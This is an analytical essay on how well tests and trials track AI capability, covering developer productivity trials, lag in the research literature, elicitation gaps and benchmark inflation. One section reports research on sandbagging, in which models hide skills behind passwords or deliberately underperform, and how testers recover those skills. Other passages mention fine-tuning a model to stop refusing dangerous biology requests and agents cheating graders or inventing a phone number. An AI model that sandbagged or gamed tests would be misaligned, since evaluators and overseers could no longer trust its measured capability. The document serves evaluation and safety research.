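Forecasters have erred in both directions. Cotra said in 2026 that she had again underestimated AI capabilities. She may have anchored on earlier models, or progress may have been unexpectedly fast. Experts were far too optimistic in their forecasts for METR's developer trial.

### Trials of people working with AI

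A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps people at work, which is hard to infer from votes or benchmarks. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer. Economists had predicted that it would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

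METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results six months later.

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning developers | Follow-up, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | February 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Results published | July 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 |
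| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the change from a slowdown to a possible speed-up, though the change looks large. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay probably put some off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Some developers worked on other things while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

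The withheld tasks were probably ones where AI helps most. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR also judges in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the true speed-up was likely larger than the raw data suggest, and calls the trial method "now unreliable".

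Selection like this can hide progress for as long as the trials continue. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on some tasks and 50% on others, and developers withhold all the 50% tasks, so the trial measures a saving of 10%. As AI improves, more tasks reach 50%, developers withhold those too, and the trial still measures 10%. In METR's study, developers withheld only some of their tasks, so the effect was weaker, but it should grow as they come to expect more from AI. This puts another ceiling on the measured saving, which correcting for lag can't remove.

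Surveys are faster and cheaper, but they probably overstate the gains. The median respondent to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, compared with working without AI. But developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later. Some of the difference between surveys and experiments may therefore reflect real progress made after the experiments.

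A newer trial design compares two AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design directly measures the improvement from one model to the next, and METR published the result on 30 November 2026, while the comparison was still useful. But the pilot used only one task, so it can't show whether the speed-up is typical.

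Trials matter most for safety when they test whether AI could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. In mid-2025, Becker and colleagues described the results of research on these risks, along with radiological and nuclear ones, as mixed. A finding that AI gave little or no help applies to the models and participants in the trial, so it becomes less reassuring each time a company releases a stronger model.

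### How far academic studies are behind

*Frontier Lag* measures how old the evidence in published research is. The researchers searched for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They kept 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or legal reasoning, and reported a numerical result. For each paper, they compared the ECI score of the strongest model tested with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

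Among the 12,668 papers with usable scores, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the auditors could analyse stated when the test took place. For the rest, the auditors assumed it took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, because researchers could then have used newer models. Assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median was 3.52. The true gap may therefore be much smaller than 10.45 points, unless researchers who report dates also tend to choose newer models.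 Papers with dates do differ from the rest in their mix of fields, since 28% of medical papers gave a date and only 5% of coding papers did.

These figures leave out the delay between testing and publication, so the gap is larger by the time readers see the results. The auditors also compared the average score of models in newly published papers with the score of the best model available in the month of publication. That gap was 7.64 points in April 2023 and 22.46 points in April 2026.

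A constant delay can't explain why the gap is widening if models improve at a steady rate. If the best ECI score rises by 10 points a year and papers are a year behind, the gap stays at 10 points. With smoothing at a constant α, the gap also settles at a constant size. So either the delay has grown or the best models have improved faster. A group of very slow researchers adds to the gap, just as slow valuers add to the lag in a property index. In 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or something older, though many of them named only "ChatGPT" and the auditors had to assume a version. The median gap for these papers was 29.35 points.

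However, a study of GPT-4 can be entirely right about GPT-4 even if better models exist, and on an easy task a newer model might do no better. The auditors didn't rerun any experiments, so they can't tell which conclusions would change with a stronger model. They found no significant difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions about AI in how far the tested models were behind the best one. They also couldn't separate the effect of peer review from that of cost or limited access to models.

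Readers often mistake a result about an old model for a statement about current AI. The auditors estimate that 52.5% of abstracts encourage this mistake by drawing conclusions about AI in general. A literature review can also smooth out a jump. If a reviewer averages equal numbers of tests from each of the past four years, a jump in the latest year raises the average by only a quarter of the jump's size. The same happens in a property index when valuers reappraise a quarter of the buildings at a time.

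A reviewer can undo this without a reverse filter by sorting results according to the model's release date, which puts the jump back in the right year, provided the papers describe what they tested. Many describe it poorly. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% of the full texts stated whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

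## The gap between what a model can do and what a test brings out

Whether a model may reason before it answers is one of many settings that affect how much of its ability a test brings out. If C is the model's true capability and g is the elicitation gap, the test measures

M = C − g

From one test to the next, the measured change is the true change minus the change in the gap:

ΔM = ΔC − Δg

A constant gap between capability and score doesn't affect the measured change. The score understates a jump only if the gap widens when the new model arrives. This can easily happen, because testers' tools and habits come from their work with older models. In this invented example, capability (C) jumps from 100 to 130 while the gap widens from 10 to 25, so the score rises by only 15. Testers then find a better scaffold, and the gap falls back to 10.

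| | Old model | New model, old scaffold | New model, better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True capability C | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Elicitation gap g | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Score M | 90 | 105 | 120 |
| Score if the gap had stayed at 10 | 90 | 120 | 120 |

The score rises by 15 when the new model comes out and by another 15 when the scaffold improves, so half of the jump appears late and without a new model. Testers can tell that the model already had this extra capability only if they retest it with the better scaffold. If they use the better scaffold only on the next model, and that model is no more capable, it will also score 120, and they will attribute to it progress made a generation earlier.

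*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that, with the benchmark team's own scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored nine points lower than the older Opus 4.1, which got 51%. Opus 4.5 leads by 27 points when each model's better result is compared, which for Opus 4.5 came from Claude Code.

The valuers' partial-adjustment rule also implies a gap between the true value and the reading. In the notation used here, it is

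g(t) = (1 − α) × [g(t − 1) + ΔC(t)]

Exponential smoothing hides a fixed share of the old gap and of any new gain in each period. AI testing would follow this pattern only if testers closed the same share of the gap each period. In the invented example, part of the gap never closes and the rest closes in one step. A reverse filter with α = 0.5 correctly turns the first rise of 15 into 30, but then adds a false rise of 15 followed by a false fall of 15. A better way to estimate g is to test the same model in several ways and compare the results.

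### Prompts

The easiest thing to change in a test is the wording of the question. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks of reasoning and medical knowledge. They compared the plain prompt of a public leaderboard with several alternatives. Using the best prompt for each model raised accuracy by an average of six percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from asking the model to reason step by step. Automated searches for better instructions and worked examples added only about 0.1 points on average.

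The gain was 12.6 points for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and 2.3 points for o3 Mini, the only one of the six trained to reason before answering. This difference changed some rankings. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34% to 21% with the plain prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude was slightly ahead, at 35.3% to 34.7%. An analyst who saw only the plain-prompt scores would have inferred a large difference in capability from a lead that disappeared when the models were asked to reason. This part of the gap between capability and test results has probably shrunk since, because many newer models reason without a special prompt.

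### Tools and scaffolds

Agents depend more on the software around them than models that only answer questions do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In the basic scaffold, ReAct, the model repeatedly takes an action and sees the result. A second scaffold splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third has the model write a full plan before it starts.

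On the harder of two sets of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point difference excludes runs spoiled by a technical fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The two alternatives to ReAct had identical tools and helped Opus by about the same amount, so the tools may account for much of the difference. Starace switched reasoning off for every model, which may also have made the scaffold matter more than it would in normal use.

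A scaffold can help one model and hurt another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied 18 models using data from the leaderboard that had published the CORE-Bench scores. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks, a specialised scaffold consistently made models cheaper and more accurate than a general one did. On GAIA, it improved some models and made others worse. At best, a better scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After adjusting for cost and the choice of benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. However, most of the comparisons used the same general scaffold as the baseline, and a stronger baseline would have made the specialised ones look less effective.

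METR found much smaller differences when it checked whether its own scaffolds were holding models back. It compared ReAct with Claude Code for Opus 4.5. For GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals before the agent acts. METR then drew thousands of random samples from the results. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown a major improvement either.

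Companies design these products mainly for people who check the work as it progresses, which may explain the result. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. METR thinks small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could make the products moderately better at its tests, so there may still be a small gap.

METR's result supports the suspicion that the CORE-Bench team's scaffold suited Opus 4.5 badly. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, proposes the more general hypothesis that an agent can do nothing without a few basic parts, improves quickly as it gets them, and then levels off. It cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that reached about 74% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

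The levelling off also appears in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, in which Vats and Golev compared three open-source scaffolds using two recent models and 50 programming tasks. A given model's success rate differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. But the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Scaffolds that score about the same with a generous token budget could therefore score very differently with a tight one.

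If this hypothesis is right, most reasonable scaffolds leave a small gap, but a bad match between a scaffold and a new model occasionally leaves a very large one. Past gaps would then poorly predict the gap from the next bad match, so they would be a poor basis for a correction with a fixed α.

### Repeated attempts

A model that fails once may succeed on a second try. McFadyen and colleagues measured this for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let the models submit up to 999 answers in a single run, and also tried splitting the same total token budget between ten separate runs. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, and the gain from raising the token budget above the usual level in published tests.

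| Benchmark | Repeated submissions in one run | Ten short runs instead of one long run | Larger token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.3 | 18.9 | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 14.2 | 28.3 | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 14.4 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10.4 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 6.4 | 2.8 | 11.7 |

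The columns come from overlapping comparisons, so they don't add up to a total gap. The FrontierMath results rest on only 12 problems.

The first two columns give a model credit if any of its answers is right, even if it couldn't have known which one to choose. How much of that credit reflects true capability depends on whether the user can check the answers. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an attack has worked, but a patient asking for medical advice usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned after each one whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. On HealthBench, models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

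Without an answer key, testers can take a majority vote among several answers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI researchers tried this on two biology tests and found no improvement. Voting can correct random slips, but it can't help much when a model usually makes the same mistake.

For *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question would remove 54% of the best single model's errors, on average across the benchmarks, and raise average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. Also giving every model ten tries, with a perfect judge to pick out any correct answer, would remove 82% of those errors and raise average accuracy to 95.2%.

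These figures are upper bounds, because someone using the models doesn't know in advance which one will be right. The perfect judge also counts lucky guesses as correct. On a test with four options per question, 21 models that guessed independently would include at least one correct answer 99.8% of the time. Fowler and colleagues' method gives 100% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but guessing alone could produce almost the same result. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is more meaningful, because a lucky guess rarely completes a task. The success rate there rises from 40.8% to 74.2%, at 47 times the cost. Even this result measures what a collection of models could do with an ideal selector, not the elicitation gap of any one model.

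### Token budgets

A limit on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take for the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions.

Suppose an agent uses 2 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and testers stop every run at 10 million. No model can then finish a task longer than 5 hours, however capable it is. If the old model could handle tasks of up to 4 hours and the new one can handle 16, the test shows a rise from 4 hours to 5 instead of a fourfold jump. The same effect appears in a real test. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.

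Raising the token limit on AISI's shorter cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower limit, that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, the same increase would take about 13 months, so the lower limit made the best models look about a year less advanced than they were.

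Small token budgets have only recently become a problem for tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report on joint tests with the company Irregular, says that larger budgets rarely improved earlier models' results because those models tended to lose track of long tasks and fail to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, new models have productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern, with no plateau, for seven models in two simulated attacks. A run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which is cheap for an attacker. Evaluators pay much more in total because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

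Larger budgets made little difference in some other areas. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the budget on SWE-Bench Pro and gained only 0.3 percentage points, but some published tests on that benchmark already allow about 16 million tokens. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two software benchmarks in the table rose by about 25%. The size of the gap therefore depends on how many tokens the original test allowed.

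METR also checked whether a tight token budget explained Claude Code's unimpressive result. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts. Some did much better when the researchers removed the limit, but most still fell short. One agent submitted a partial file after using only about 1% of its budget, so its problem was poor judgement about when to stop.

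### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

Testers can also train the model further, as attackers realistically could when anyone can download its weights. Wallace and colleagues did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release, to estimate what a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could achieve. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, gave it a web browser and trained it on biology problems.

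On a biology test with long written answers, the original model scored zero because it refused to respond. After training, it scored above the human experts, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it performed better in biology. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite being trained specifically for that task. It also did worse than OpenAI's o3 on almost all of OpenAI's own biology tests.

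A score of zero caused by refusals clearly doesn't measure ability, and testers can correct it by removing the refusals. The rest of the gain is harder to classify. Fine-tuning may bring out something the model could already do, or it may teach the model something new. In the second case, C has risen along with M, and the original score did not understate C. Because true capability depends on the resources available, a model has a higher true capability for an attacker who can retrain it than for one who can only use it through a company's website.

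Nobody knows an ordinary model's true capability, C, so nobody can tell how much of the gap a method has closed. Researchers get around this by building models with a known ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the skills back, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow area. Without demonstrations, the researchers could often recover the skills by rewarding good answers, but less reliably.

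More recent work has tried to make the hidden skills harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used a password-locked model and a second version that was trained further, so that its internal processing changed as well as its answers when the password was missing. The researchers recovered part of the hidden ability just by writing the beginning of the model's response. They then compared the model's internal activity with and without this help to find which components to alter.

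These experiments suggest that a tester with good demonstrations can close much of the gap. But an unexpected jump may involve a skill for which nobody has prepared demonstrations, and good ones are expensive to make for the hardest tasks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also warns that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that deliberately underperforms, a problem that no statistical correction can solve.

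### Expressing the gains as training compute

The effects of these methods are hard to compare because each method works on different tasks. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023 by converting each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Some techniques had the same effect as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute, and one agent scaffold had the same effect as about a tenfold increase. AISI's five- to twentyfold range uses the same kind of measure.

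A single multiplier for a method is convenient, but it is accurate only if the method helps different models by similar amounts. Scaffolds have become much more complex since 2023, and their effects now vary too much between models for one number to describe them. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Code would have a large multiplier for Opus 4.5 and one below 1 for Opus 4.1.

Companies can also train their models inside the scaffolds they sell. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this gives Claude Code an advantage with Claude models, though they can't confirm it from their data. If they are right, the advantage comes from pairing a model with the scaffold it was trained in, so an analyst can't add it to another model's score.

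A larger token budget raises the cost of every task, whereas a company pays for extra training only once. Two methods with the same training-compute equivalent could therefore differ greatly in how many people can afford to use them.

### Whether the gap is growing

Some parts of the gap are shrinking. The reasoning model in Aali and colleagues' study gained least from better prompts. On all five benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models gained less from splitting the budget between several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Each comparison includes only six models, but the pattern makes sense if newer models get more out of a single long run.

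Tight token budgets now understate what models can do by more than they used to. AISI's cyber tests show this most clearly, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and that they didn't always use fewer tokens. A model that can suddenly handle much longer tasks therefore needs a larger budget to show it, and testers who keep last year's limit will miss part of the gain.

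The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models depend less on scaffolds. Starace expected that they would, and on GAIA's easier questions that pattern held across the three Claude models. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5 (the smallest model), 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the differences were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on the scaffold at least as much as the others. The models come from the same family but differ in size, so they are an imperfect guide to how this dependence changes over time.

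On CORE-Bench, switching to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4's score by 14 points and Sonnet 4.5's by 18. The newer Opus model also gained more than the older one. The benchmark's team suggests that detailed instructions written for weaker models may hold stronger ones back. If so, the gap would grow whenever testers kept a scaffold unchanged for too long. METR's results suggest that a simple scaffold with few instructions may avoid the problem.

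The gap also depends on how much work testers put into each model. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others. Outsiders often can't estimate these differences because many papers don't report their settings, which is part of what *Frontier Lag* calls the "publication elicitation gap".

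McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing old and new models over the same wide range of token budgets. This shows whether a new model has improved only at high budgets, which a test with a single low limit would miss. Gundlach and colleagues suggest running a model with several scaffolds and keeping the best score when the aim is to find its maximum ability.

Keeping the best score can also make M too high. If four scaffolds are equally good, and each score has an independent random error of about 3 points, the highest of the four will be about 3 points too high on average. This overestimate grows with the number of scaffolds, so a model tested with many scaffolds can appear more capable than one tested with only a few. Testers can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

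## Where test scores run ahead of useful ability

Keeping the best of several scores slightly overstates a model's ability. Critics of AI testing argue that the tests themselves overstate it far more, so a model can do very well on a benchmark and still be of limited use at work. If they are right, an analyst who assumes tests miss capability and always adjusts scores upwards will often make the estimate worse.

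In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) say they think benchmarks both overstate and understate AI capability. They argue that benchmarks overstate it because evaluators have to specify a task precisely before a program can grade it, and a company can train a model on any task specified that precisely.

### How a score gets too high

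The simplest fault is that a test's questions and answers are in the training data, so a model can repeat a solution instead of working it out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, looked for this problem in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's first suite. METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without public solutions.

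Suppose a model can really solve 40% of a set of tasks, and then memorises the answers to a representative 34% of the whole set. Its score rises to about 60% with no change in ability. This is close to a worst case, since a model doesn't memorise everything in its training data. Witkin has no estimate of how much METR's models memorised.

Keeping the test secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because a company can train on tasks that closely resemble it. Kapoor and colleagues note that leading platforms for running agent tests, such as Harbor, are also training platforms. A model trained this way gets better at that kind of task, but the improvement may not carry over to anything else. The training can even make a model less useful. A model that always guesses will get more multiple-choice medical questions right than one that admits uncertainty, but it will be worse at helping a doctor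 decide.

Automatic scoring can also pass work that a person would reject. METR found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues give a small example from their own experiment, in which they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent did so with one avoidable human intervention, but it invented a phone number for Apple's review form. A program that checked only whether the app had reached the store would have given it full marks.

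The same experiment supports the opposite complaint, that benchmarks miss things models can do. An agent in an ordinary benchmark might have failed at the first CAPTCHA because nobody would have been there to help it. Developing the app cost $25 in tokens, and Kapoor and colleagues warn app stores to expect large numbers of automated submissions.

The last mechanism is that test tasks are cleaner than real ones. As Witkin recounts, METR acknowledged in its original paper that none of its tasks involved other agents, very few penalized a single mistake, and the environment typically changed only when the agent changed it. METR rated its tasks for such "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The result is now old, since the newest models in the paper date from early 2025.

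Clean tasks affect the human times too. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people who knew the field but not the project. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders. A task that METR counts as five hours long might therefore take an insider between 17 minutes and an hour. Witkin adds that METR paid its testers by the hour, which rewarded slowness, though it also offered bonuses for speed.

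Some errors in the human times instead make models look less capable. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if someone gives up after ten hours, that time doesn't count toward the task's length. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. That is much smaller than a factor of five, so on balance METR's hours probably overstate models' ability relative to an experienced employee.

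### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work. He used ECI scores to estimate models' horizons on METR's tasks, and compared these with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

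Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the internal figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The smaller ratios are fairer because they match the models on both sides of the comparison. The 26.7-hour estimate is also well above the 16 hours at which METR's old suite became unreliable.

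Even the ratio of 33 compares two different quantities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured success with an AI classifier, which looked at researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

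OpenAI updated its method in November and reported success without any intervention. The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows come from a rough calculation that fits METR's S-curve through those two points, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
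|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, although this estimate requires extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. The 80% horizon had hardly grown since March, which fits Naam's claim that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmarks. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in the same seven months. METR's doubling time of 131 days would give about threefold growth over that period, so the internal trend at 50% success looks much like the benchmark trend.

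One reason for the difference may be that employees sometimes ask for the impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Such requests fail however short they are. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, and success on the rest falls with length at the rate typical of METR's tasks. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon by four-fifths. Its 50% horizon shrinks by only a third. If 20% of requests were impossible, no task would be short enough for an 80% success rate. METR tries to remove such failures by fixing broken tasks and writing clear instructions, so 80% horizons from its suite are especially hard to compare with those from an office.

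The human times may also differ. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, METR's factor of 5 to 18 alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. That factor comes from one organisation's code, so it may not apply to OpenAI's work.

OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If monitoring fell from half to a quarter of a set of these two kinds of task, the overall success rate would drop from 52% to about 39%, even if the agents stayed the same. Success rates can therefore understate progress as people trust agents with harder work, much as withheld tasks led METR's trials with developers to understate it.

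Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that humans remained involved in the parts that AI was starting to automate. This supports Naam's general point that high scores don't translate directly into faster research. It doesn't settle whether the right horizon is nine minutes, because other things, such as a shortage of computing power, can keep research slow even if agents can finish long tasks.

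So Naam's ratios probably exaggerate how far the benchmarks are off, perhaps by a lot, but he seems to be right about the direction. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

### Tasks that need judgement

In its November update, METR tested models on some of the work that automatic scoring leaves out. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

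Training may explain part of this weakness. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works best when a program can check them. No program can check whether a new evaluation is worth running. Time horizons also vary greatly by type of work. Kapoor and colleagues report that horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter on tasks where agents must operate a computer by sight than on text-based tasks.

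However, METR's results also show improvement. Models a year ago were "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Both results can hold only if a design can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use. Someone who counted only useful designs would have found none either time and concluded that nothing had changed.

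A demanding test of real work can therefore accurately measure how useful models are now but be slow to show that they are improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues recommend, which give an agent one long, messy real task, have a similar weakness. Researchers run them only a few times, so luck can affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. Because many use the live internet, a later agent may also find help online that didn't exist a year earlier. These evaluations are better for showing that something has become possible than for measuring how fast models improve.

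### Why a score can be both too high and too slow

An overstatement, like the elicitation gap, distorts the measured change between models only if its size differs between them. The table gives three invented cases.

| | Useful ability, before and after | Score, before and after | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant overstatement of 30 | 20 → 60 | 50 → 90 | +40 | +40 |
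| Overstatement of 40, test ceiling at 90 | 40 → 80 | 80 → 90 | +40 | +10 |
| Answers leak between the two tests | 20 → 20 | 30 → 60 | 0 | +30 |

In the second case, the score is too high both times but shows only a quarter of the jump. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 may have had both faults, because it was probably too high as a guide to real jobs and came from a suite that Cotra calls nearly saturated.

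METR also defends its chart by separating the level of the horizons from the timing of the trend. It argued in its original paper that even if the horizons were wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead, in under a decade, to agents that can do software tasks that take people days or weeks. Witkin replies that the errors may vary by task. If expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, insiders' times would be closer together, and horizons measured in those times would grow more slowly. METR did find similar exponential trends in several other domains, at different levels, which is some evidence that the growth isn't specific to its software tasks.

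A constant error in level still affects forecasts of when useful work will reach a given level. If useful horizons were 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, and both doubled every 131 days, useful work would reach today's benchmark level in about 22 months. With a ratio of 5, it would take 10 months. But if a new model suddenly made both horizons four times as long, the jump would appear in both at once, so the benchmark score would give no advance notice of it despite being ahead of useful work.

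When test scores suddenly start to overstate ability by more than before, the change can look like a jump in ability, as in the third case. The same could happen if a company starts training on tasks that resemble the test, or if a new model is the first to find a loophole in the grading. METR guards against this by searching its runs for cheating, both automatically and by hand, and having several people review the suspicious ones. A sudden rise is more convincing if it also appears on new tasks of a different kind, or in people's ordinary work. OpenAI's internal success rates roughly doubled between March and October, so the benchmark improvement over those months is unlikely to have come only from training towards the tests.

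A correction that can only raise estimates would make a false jump worse. Suppose true capability stays at 20 while leaked answers push the score from 20 to 35. An analyst who suspects smoothing and applies the reverse filter with α = 0.4 gets 57.5, which triggers a safety rule set at 55. The filter would return to 35 at the next reading, but an analyst who allows only upward corrections would keep the higher figure. Adding a standard 10 points for weak elicitation gives 45, a smaller error at first, but the error lasts as long as the score stays at 35.

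Property analysts would eventually discover such a mistake, when buildings sold for less than the corrected values. But if an AI model falls short of its corrected score, someone who believes tests always understate capability can blame poor elicitation and raise the estimate again.

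## Applying corrections and early indicators to capability tracking

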